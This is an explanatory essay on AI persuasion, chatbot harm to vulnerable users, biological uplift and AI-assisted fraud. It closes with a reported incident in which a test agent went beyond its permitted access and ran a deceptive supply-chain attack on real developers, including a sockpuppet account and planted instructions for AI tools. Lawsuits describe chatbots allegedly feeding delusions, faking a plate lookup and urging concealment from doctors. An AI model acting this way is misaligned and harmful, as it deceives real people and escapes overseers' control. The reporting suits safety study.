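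Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect measured in a survey would remain in the real world for YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14 per cent, but answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, so the experts have only a rough idea.

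Trials could also underestimate an AI's influence, because most participants talk to the AI for 15 minutes or less, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year may come to trust it. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations change beliefs further or only restore the effect that has faded.

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, sceptics made a broader argument that AI could do little damage by producing more misinformation. Misinformation was already easy to make, they said, most of it went unnoticed, and anyone who wanted a false story could already find one. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case with newer evidence. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion to remain difficult. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters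 More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people see it.

The donation trial contradicts part of this argument, because it shows that AI can add something even when persuasive material is already abundant. The internet did not already offer unlimited ten-minute conversations with someone who answers every question. Before AI, Save the Children had plenty of leaflets and advertisements, and canvassers who knew the charity well, but Claude raised more than three times as much extra money as the canvassers did.

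But the trial doesn't weaken the argument about attention, because the researchers paid everyone to take part. Even if the effect were the same with people's own money, raising £1 million at an extra 21.3 pence per person would take about 4.7 million conversations. Getting that many people to spend ten minutes talking is much harder than working out what to say to them.

### From an advertisement to a changed mind

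Chen and colleagues tested how many people would talk to a political chatbot they came across on social media. They bought advertisements from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offering $1 to anyone who had a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.88 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

In one of their survey experiments, a similar chatbot had argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower university fees that state residents pay. It raised the share of people who agreed by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points after a month, so 38 per cent of the effect lasted. These figures count people who support the policy, so they can be multiplied:

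people contacted × share who engage × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts = people still persuaded

For a million people who see the advertisement, this gives:

1,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38 = about 440 people

About 8,800 people have a conversation, roughly 1,150 change their minds, and about 440 of those changes last a month. If the effect then faded as much as it did in the trials against debaters, perhaps 170 would last ten months. All these numbers are probably too high, because they assume that people who click on an advertisement are as persuadable as people in a survey. Chen and colleagues noticed that survey participants engaged more with the chatbot.

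If nobody offered the dollar, engagement could easily fall tenfold, to 0.088 per cent, and only about 44 people would still be persuaded after a month. A better AI could not make up for a much larger fall, because the immediate effect can't rise above 100 points, less than eight times the 13 points it had here. Engagement could rise more than a hundredfold before everyone who saw the advertisement was talking to the chatbot. Changing how many people the AI reaches could therefore change its influence much more than improving its arguments could, which supports Tappin's case.

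A few hundred people can still decide an election if they vote where the margin is small enough. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But a persuader would have to predict where the margin would be that small, and the other side would be trying to do the same.

### The cost of persuading one voter

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of persuading one voter, counting only the effect that remained after about a month. Recruiting people through Meta advertisements, without paying them to take part, cost $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per voter persuaded at five lasting changes of mind per hundred conversations. Offering people $1 reduced the cost per voter to $53, and recruiting them through a survey website reduced it to $48. They estimated that ordinary video advertisements would cost $100 per voter. Hedrih (2026) reports nearly the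 same range, $48 to $75, from the later journal version of their paper in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of one assumption. For the advertisements, Chen and colleagues used the most pessimistic expert's answer and assumed that only 1 per cent of the survey effect would survive in the real world. For the chatbot they assumed that all of it would. They say openly that this could flatter the chatbot. Using the median expert's 14 per cent instead gives very different results:

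| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video advertisements | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent for advertisements, 100 per cent for the chatbot (published estimate) | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14 per cent for advertisements, 100 per cent for the chatbot | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14 per cent for both | $7 | $340–530 |

The last row may understate how well the chatbot compares, because people who choose to have a conversation are paying attention, while people waiting for a YouTube advertisement to finish may not be. But the table doesn't support a confident claim that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes. The comparison also used a video for the human side and models from 2024 and early 2025. The later models that beat professional canvassers would presumably do somewhat better.

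Cheaper AI would barely reduce the $3.68 cost, because running the chatbot accounted for only about five cents of it. The rest was spent on getting someone to talk to it. Only an online agent could pay for that itself. A messaging system could write to strangers directly, but they could ignore it.

A chatbot that people already use doesn't face this cost. Suppose it had a billion users, and one in a hundred discussed a particular policy with it. If it had the same five-point effect after a month, it would have changed 500,000 people's minds without buying any advertisements. Changing as many through the Meta campaign would take over a billion views. But the chatbot would have to argue for the same side in ten million conversations, and a suspicious user could publish any of them.

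## What harm can reach the world through an AI's own users?

A popular chatbot already has the attention that a political campaign would have to buy. Some of its users are suicidal or losing touch with reality, and no ethics committee would allow them into a persuasion trial. A few are planning to hurt somebody. Users start the conversations themselves, so the chatbot needs no false identity or way to contact strangers. Almost all of the evidence therefore concerns answer-only systems. When a vulnerable user comes to harm, there is usually no sign that any human or AI had that as a goal, but a user who asks for help with an attack has chosen to cause harm.

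### How a chatbot can make a crisis worse

Suppose a man sees the same grey car outside his house three nights in a row and asks a chatbot whether someone is watching him. A friend would probably say it belongs to someone visiting a neighbour. A chatbot that agrees too readily might tell him to trust his instincts, and by the next night he might assume he is being watched and ask who sent the car.

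Chatbots tend to agree with users because of how companies train them. People compare possible replies and pick the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like it. Since people often like to hear that they are right, the model can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong, which researchers call *sycophancy*. This does little damage to someone who wants praise for a wedding speech, but it can harm someone who suspects a conspiracy or writes that nobody would miss them, because they need somebody to question what they believe.

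Long conversations can make this worse. An LLM writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far. After two hundred messages about surveillance, the text reads like a thriller, and a reply that continues the plot may fit it better than one that questions it. A new chat normally starts without that history, but a chatbot with a memory can bring up the grey car again.

Meanwhile the man writes with more certainty each night, and the chatbot supports him more confidently in return. A friend would eventually get tired of the subject, or phone his sister. The chatbot is still available at four in the morning, and an answer-only system can't phone anyone. That restriction limits the damage it can do, but it also prevents it from getting him help.

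Lawyers for people suing OpenAI describe much the same process in a motion published with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner and flattery to make users dependent on it, and that chatbots can cause psychosis. The process is plausible, but we can't infer from that how often it happens or whether it can make a healthy person ill.

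### How many users are in crisis?

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of its users show signs of a crisis in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any sign of suicidal thoughts) | 0.15 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
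| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 per cent | 0.03 per cent |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* therefore estimates that about 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million show signs of suicidal intent. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them twice.

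Even the individual figures are uncertain, because automated systems that look for rare events raise many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a million are in crisis. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them finds 900 and misses 100. If it wrongly flags just one in a thousand of the other 999,000, that adds 999 people, so more than half of those it flags are not in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives, and that its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

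The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. US government surveys find that about one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will get messages from many people in crisis even if it has no effect on them.

Much depends on how the model replies. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 per cent, both in conversations about suicide and in those about other mental health emergencies. In difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 to 92 per cent for psychosis and similar problems, and from 77 to 91 per cent for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so we cannot infer from these results that 9 per cent of the 1.2 million people got a bad reply.

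OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about which replies were acceptable. Still, such a large change within a few months suggests that bad replies depend heavily on training and are not an inevitable result of letting people talk to a machine. OpenAI did not measure how the replies affected the people who read them.

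### What the families allege

Most of what the public knows about those people comes from lawsuits. Megan Garcia filed one of the earliest in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the design of Character Technologies' app, which lets people talk to fictional characters, had contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her main claims about the design and the lack of warnings to proceed. The parties later settled.

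Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she treated the chatbot as a product, which matters because American product liability law generally doesn't cover services. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. A judge at that stage asks only whether the allegations would justify a claim if they were true, and the case settled before anyone had to prove that the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

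Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies this. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company argued that, if anything could be called a cause, it was Adam's misuse of ChatGPT.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine v. OpenAI* with 11 other cases, over Matthew Raine's objection, and paused them all until they had a trial judge. Five of the eight cases described in the lawyers' motion concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order settled how the courts would manage the cases but did not address whether ChatGPT had caused any harm, and no court has yet decided that question for the Raines.

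In March 2026, a Florida man's father filed *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit over the company's Gemini chatbot. His son, Jonathan Gavalas, 36, began using Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel, and died that October, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*. The family's lawyers allege that within days of his first use, the conversations resembled a romance. They say he came to believe Gemini was his conscious "AI wife", and they allege that it encouraged him to kill himself so that the two could be together.

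Before that, the lawyers allege, Gemini sent him on missions. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* describes one in which he drove more than 90 minutes to a storage facility near Miami International Airport, carrying knives and tactical gear. Gemini had allegedly told him to intercept a vehicle carrying a humanoid robot and to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no witnesses. No vehicle came. When he sent Gemini a photograph of a car's licence plate, it allegedly said it was checking the plate, and then that the people in the car had followed him home.

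If this is accurate, an answer-only system came close to causing violence against strangers. It apparently had no way to look up the plate, but it could claim to have done so, and Gavalas had no easy way to check. He supplied the transport and the weapons. The attack failed because the story was fiction and there was nothing to attack, but another delusion could involve a real person.

Google replied that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him many times to a crisis hotline. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can give someone a hotline number and later return to the story. The suit is pending, and no court has found the allegations true.

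Another case did involve a real person. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, in Connecticut. Representatives of both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions, including his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's suit merely because a similar suit for hers was under way in a state court. Soelberg had struggled with alcohol after a divorce, so a court would have to separate ChatGPT's effect from that of problems he already had.

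Ordinary bad advice can also endanger people who aren't delusional. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned this with her and urged her not to tell her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model she used was no longer available. If ChatGPT did urge her not to tell her doctors, that may matter more than the bad plan, because a doctor who knew could have stopped it.

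*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints against OpenAI in two days of October 2026. Eight are from state attorneys general, who accuse the company of making false claims about safety.

### Why the cases don't settle the question of cause

The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 72,000 deaths among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of these people would have talked to it shortly beforehand, and some would have told it how they felt. Lawyers could therefore find distressing conversations whether or not chatbots cause deaths.

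The cases that reach court are also a skewed sample. Families sue when the conversations look bad, and their lawyers quote the worst passages. Conversations in which a chatbot helped, for example by persuading someone to phone a doctor, don't lead to lawsuits.

A serious effect could easily go unnoticed. By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 5 per cent, about 3,600 more people would die each year, which is in the middle band of harm. The deaths would be spread over many countries whose suicide rates already change from year to year. A 5 per cent reduction in risk would save as many people and be just as hard to see.

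Unlike national statistics, chat logs show what a person believed before a particular reply and what they wrote afterwards. If someone expresses doubts, the chatbot dismisses them, and the person then acts, the log is better evidence of influence than the mere fact that they used a chatbot. Gavalas's lawyers describe a similar exchange, alleging that he asked whether he and Gemini were in a very realistic role-playing game and that Gemini dismissed the question. A complete log might persuade a jury that the chatbot contributed to one death, but it couldn't show what would have happened without the chatbot or how many other users are in danger.

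To find out, researchers would need to compare similar people who received different replies. They could not ethically give suicidal people a chatbot that they expected to make things worse. But a company that already plans to replace a model with a safer one could switch randomly chosen users a few weeks early and compare them with the rest. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model in many of these lawsuits, from its consumer app in February 2026. If it had withdrawn the model from users in random order, the withdrawal could have been a useful experiment.

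By a standard calculation, a study would need about 18 million people in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent rise in suicides. Only a few companies have that many users, and they would need a way to learn who had died without invading users' privacy. A study of more common outcomes, such as hospital visits or calls to crisis lines, would need far fewer people. Researchers could also measure whether volunteers become more certain of false beliefs after talking for weeks to a more agreeable version of a chatbot. That would test part of the process but wouldn't measure how often that process ends in death.

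### Users who already intend harm

A user who has already decided to hurt someone doesn't need persuading, so the harm an AI adds depends on how much more it helps them than a search engine and a library would.

For many crimes, a chatbot may add little to what the criminal could already do. Relatives of people shot at Florida State University in 2025 have sued OpenAI over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. One widow alleges that the chatbot failed to recognise the threat. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of these suits, arguing that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. Gunmen killed many people in America before chatbots existed, and the facts they needed were not hard to find, so a chatbot doesn't remove the main obstacle to such an attack, though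 it might encourage the attacker or help him plan.

Biological weapons are different because very few people have the skills to make one, and an infectious disease could kill far more people than the attacker directly exposed. An AI that could replace years of training would therefore greatly increase the danger.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked separately on five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence,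 though none involved a dangerous virus. Nobody taught them the procedures, so they had to work out what to do and which materials to ask for.

The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI did not measurably help, but with only nine successes, the trial was unlikely to detect a benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

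The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also compatible with AI reducing success by about a quarter. They estimated the probability that AI helps at all at about 86 per cent. They added this analysis after completion rates turned out so low, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned test.

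Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong details for a harder task, and novices didn't know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a delicate movement than to follow a description of one. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

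*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a study carried out on computers. In it, 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and solved problems on screen, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the companies' safeguards.

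Both studies mostly used models from the same period, so better models don't explain the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both, suggests that AI may help much more with analysis on a computer than with physical laboratory work, which fits the two results. But the on-screen study was small, some participants had experience of testing language models, and correct answers are a different measure from finished laboratory work. The studies therefore don't show exactly how much of the benefit is lost when people move from computer analysis to laboratory work.

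### What the laboratory trial leaves open

AI companies make decisions without waiting for large trials. They set thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, and test each new model against them. Anthropic ran its own uplift trials on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials showed notable uplift in plans for acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter protections.

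Anthropic's judgements about its 2026 models are more worrying, but also more specific. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. These conclusions don't contradict the laboratory trial, because a well-resourced group may have trained staff who can recognise a wrong answer and carry out a correct one. However, they are a developer's assessment of its own model, and they provide little evidence about whether a novice could now do more than the novices of 2025.

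No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. Newer models may give fewer wrong details, and people may have become better at using them. A model that watches through a camera and corrects someone's technique might also overcome the weakness that led both groups to use YouTube. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

A real attack would be harder than the trial in some ways. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials. An attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, then combine all the steps into one project, which nobody in the trial had to do. The safety filters were also off in the trial, whereas an attacker would have to get round them or find a model without any. The trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not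 turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a newer model and a year to work.

### Many victims or a few attackers

A chatbot that reinforces delusions can reach hundreds of thousands of vulnerable people, but it usually harms one person at a time. Biological uplift matters to very few users, any one of whom might kill a great many people. One calculation can make the two easier to compare:

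expected extra deaths = people who try × change in their chance of success × deaths if they succeed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year seriously attempt a biological attack that would kill a million people if it succeeded, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, the expected toll would rise by 420 deaths a year. It would rise by 1,620 if the multiplier were 2.62, and fall by 260 if it were 0.74.

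Applying figures from a student laboratory to a real attack is a big leap. But the example shows that rare attackers and modest uplift can produce an expected death toll about as large as that from a small change in the suicide risk of 800 million people. The example also leaves out anyone who tries only because a chatbot made the attack seem possible. An uplift trial can't detect this effect, because the researchers tell every participant to try.

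Average harm doesn't show whether a company would have time to correct its model. If a model contributed to thousands of separate deaths in a year, the company could notice the pattern and retrain it, and each improvement would protect some people. But a single successful biological attack could reach the highest band of harm before anyone could correct the model. Safeguards that stop 99 attackers out of 100 may be inadequate if the hundredth can carry out such an attack.

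None of this evidence shows an AI choosing to harm anyone. An answer-only system with that goal would have to wait for a suitable user, although one with hundreds of millions of users might not wait long. The Gavalas allegations suggest that a delusional user might do a surprising amount on a chatbot's instructions. But such a user would be an unreliable accomplice, because friends might notice, the police might stop him on the way, or the same delusion could lead him to harm himself first. Gavalas died about two months after he started using Gemini. A skilled and mentally healthy accomplice would be far more useful for a year-long plan, but much harder to deceive for that long.

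## Can an AI trick people into acting against their interests?

A fraudster needs to deceive someone only until the money has gone, and people made a living this way long before AI.

Social engineering usually goes through several stages. Suppose a school is replacing its roof. A fraudster reads about the work in the school's newsletter, chooses the school as a target, and finds out that the bursar pays the bills. As a pretext, or false reason for getting in touch, he poses as the roofing company's new accounts manager. Over the next few days he builds rapport by answering a question about the guarantee and sympathising about the rain. Then he tells the bursar that the company has changed banks and asks her to send the next payment to a new account.

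LLMs reduce the work involved in most of this. A model with web search can read newsletters from thousands of schools, and it can write the accounts manager's emails in any language without the mistakes that used to give fraudsters away. LLMs probably save the most work in building rapport, because a person can keep up only so many conversations at once. Making the request never took much work, since it takes one sentence. LLMs help less after the request, because somebody still has to open the bank account and move the money before the bank can recall it.

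An answer-only system could draft the emails for the fraudster to send, and a messaging system could handle the whole correspondence. Only an online agent could also do the research and try to open the account.

### Phishing trials

The best-known trial of AI phishing is now mostly of historical interest because it used older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked on a link. Generic phishing emails got 12 per cent to click. Emails that human experts had tailored to each person got 54 per cent, the same as emails that the AI had researched and written by itself. When a person could correct the AI's work, 56 per cent clicked.

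Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI's emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 73 per cent. The trial can't show that AI and experts are equally good at phishing, but the gap between tailored and generic emails is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Personal information seems to matter much more here than in the political trials, where it barely helped. Knowing someone's age and occupation does little to improve an argument about planning law, but a false invoice is far more believable if the sender knows about the roof. The AI found such details by itself, and they were accurate and useful for 88 per cent of the volunteers. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for someone with enough targets.

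Later results vary widely. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, got several leading chatbots to write phishing emails despite their safety training, then tested the emails on 108 older volunteers. About 11 per cent fell for them. The earlier study used different emails and recruited different people, so comparing the two results doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. Heiding and Lermen also had no human-written emails for comparison, so their result doesn't show how much the AI added. In a much larger study at an American university, Bethany and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to about 9,000 people over 11 months. The LLM-written emails did about as well as those written by professional communicators.

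The choice of pretext can matter more than who writes the email. In a study of whether training protects people from phishing, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Fewer than 2 per cent clicked on a link about updating a password, but about 31 per cent clicked on one about a change to holiday policy.

All of these studies measure an early step toward harm. Someone who clicks a link may close the page when it asks for a password, and a stolen password may be useless without a code from the owner's phone. In every study, a person also chose the goal for the AI.

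### A week of conversation

Romance scams depend much more on rapport. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which operators spend weeks building a relationship by text before they suggest a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal gangs traffic many of these operators into guarded compounds and force them to run the scams. The researchers interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of the business. They concluded that 87 per cent of the work was routine conversation that an LLM could take over, and that many gangs already used LLMs.

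They then had 22 volunteers text with human and LLM operators for a week, without telling the volunteers which were which. At the end, the operators asked them to install a harmless app. When the LLM asked, 46 per cent complied, compared with 18 per cent for the human operators. The volunteers also trusted the LLM more.

This is the closest anyone has come to a controlled trial of a romance scam, but the percentages are based on only a handful of people. Installing a harmless app is also much less risky than handing over a pension. Still, the result suggests that an LLM can keep up a friendship for a week without being recognized as an AI, which a ten-minute trial could not have shown.

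Commercial safety filters flagged none of the scam conversations. A message such as "Did you sleep well?" is innocent in itself, and a filter that checks only the text can't detect the conversation's harmful purpose until someone mentions an investment.

### What the fraud figures can't separate

Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI's annual report, which covers more than a million complaints. Fraud accounted for about $17.7 billion of this. About 22,000 of the complaints involved AI, with losses of $893 million, or roughly 4 per cent of all reported losses.

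The true share could be higher or lower. The bursar can't tell whether an LLM wrote the accounts manager's emails, so she would probably not mention AI when she reported the theft. But a victim who notices that a scammer's photograph is AI-generated may report an AI fraud, even if a stolen photograph would have worked just as well. The $893 million covers losses in which somebody noticed or suspected AI, and nobody knows how much of it would have been lost without AI.

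The trend over time also doesn't show whether AI has increased fraud. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, with almost all of that rise coming before ChatGPT was released, and then took three years to double again. AI may have kept losses rising when they would otherwise have levelled off, but fraud was growing at least as fast without it.

### Many small thefts and one very large one

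The amount that a fraud brings in depends on three things:

money taken = people contacted × share who pay × average payment

As a made-up example, suppose one person pays a fraudster $500 for every 10,000 messages sent. A million messages would bring in $50,000 from 100 victims. Reaching $1 billion, where the middle band of harm begins, would take 2 million victims and 20 billion messages. Even an AI that was ten times as convincing would need to send 2 billion messages, which would give email providers and banks plenty of chances to notice the fraud.

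Victims of real frauds often lose far more each. The average loss per complaint to the FBI is about $20,000, although a few enormous losses pull that figure up. At that average, stealing $1 billion would require 50,000 victims. A single AI system would reach the middle band in a year if it ran one-twentieth of the fraud and other internet crime that Americans report. The conversations needed don't rule this out, since organised gangs already hold them on a huge scale. It would be harder to collect the money through thousands of accounts without losing the accounts.

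Sending more messages helps less with a single enormous theft, because few people can transfer a billion dollars. In the best-known AI fraud against a company, which gives some idea of the limits, the fraudsters stole about $25.6 million. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing until the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to join a video call. The others on the call were all deepfakes (realistic AI-made video and sound), which the police believed the fraudsters had prepared in advance from public footage. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts before checking with head office.

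People planned and ran this fraud, and the AI supplied the faces and voices. Without those faces and voices, the employee would probably have stayed suspicious, so the AI seems to have mattered a good deal. But reaching $1 billion would take 39 frauds of this size, and each would need another employee who could send millions without a second person stopping the payment.

Larger frauds than the one against Arup have succeeded without AI. Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, took more than $120 million from Google and Facebook by posing as one of their suppliers, using forged invoices and ordinary emails. He got nearly five times as much as the Arup fraudsters because his victims routinely paid that supplier huge sums and kept paying him for two years.

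In a larger theft in February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. They broke into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, apparently after deceiving the developer. They then changed what Bybit's staff saw on screen, so that the staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. The theft falls in the middle band, but it required hacking as well as social engineering. An online agent that was also a skilled hacker might manage something similar, while a messaging system would need human hackers to do the technical work.

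### An agent that chose to deceive

In all these frauds and trials, a person had decided to deceive somebody. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack, the agents began deceiving strangers without being asked to.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, in which the institute asked agents to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. It ran the challenge 122 times on two such networks, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

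That agent followed much the same steps as the fraudster with the roofing invoice. It searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish code and review one another's changes, and chose a project unrelated to the test. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the developer's email address used a domain name that the agent had already seen in the simulated network. The agent took this as a sign that controlling the project would get it into the target. It opened an account under an invented name and offered the project an improvement that contained hidden malicious code. This is a *supply-chain attack*, in which the attacker tampers with software that the real target is expected to install.

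Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, saw the proposed change and warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent edited its code to look harmless and argued with him. Then it commented from a second account, posing as a satisfied user who had checked the code independently. A summary of the agent's reasoning, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), shows that it planned to delay this comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

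Demir later told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI, and that he began to doubt his conclusion when both accounts disagreed with him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help him examine it, and found that he had been right. The project's maintainer refused the change.

The agent also emailed two developers under false names, sometimes with malicious files, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools to find. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful.

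AISI's security team noticed the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, when data left one of the test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The activity had been going on since 25 July because nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked.

### How much the test conditions explain

To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. It had assumed that models with alignment training would avoid social engineering without being told, so it hadn't instructed them to. A reader's comment under Schneier's post on the incident quotes this line from the prompt: "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". In some runs, the wrong instructions also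 made the task look impossible by the intended route.

Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in these conditions. After reading the published prompt, the security expert Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in their instructions rather than broken them. Anthropic made a similar argument in an August statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI’s agents created fake online profiles to target real people*. It said that the prompts had set no specific restrictions on using the internet, and that the "deliberately permissive conditions" were not representative of its production models.

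OpenAI gave a different account, saying that both of its agent's actions had used the internet in ways the prompt forbade, Shepparton News reports. The instructions varied between runs, which may explain why the two companies disagree.

The conditions explain how the agents could reach strangers, and they are also why the rate of one run in five shouldn't be applied to ordinary users. They explain less about why an agent would invent a person to discredit somebody who had caught it out. Some agents behaved this way even when they had the right instructions for solving the task as intended. A firm that hired a human tester would not expect to have to forbid this behavior.

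People had given Mythos 5 the goal of finding the data, and it chose deception as a way to reach that goal. The phishing and romance trials show that AI-written messages can deceive people, and this incident shows that an agent may try to deceive them without being told to. It doesn't show an agent succeeding or wanting to hurt anybody.

### Did the agent know its targets were real?

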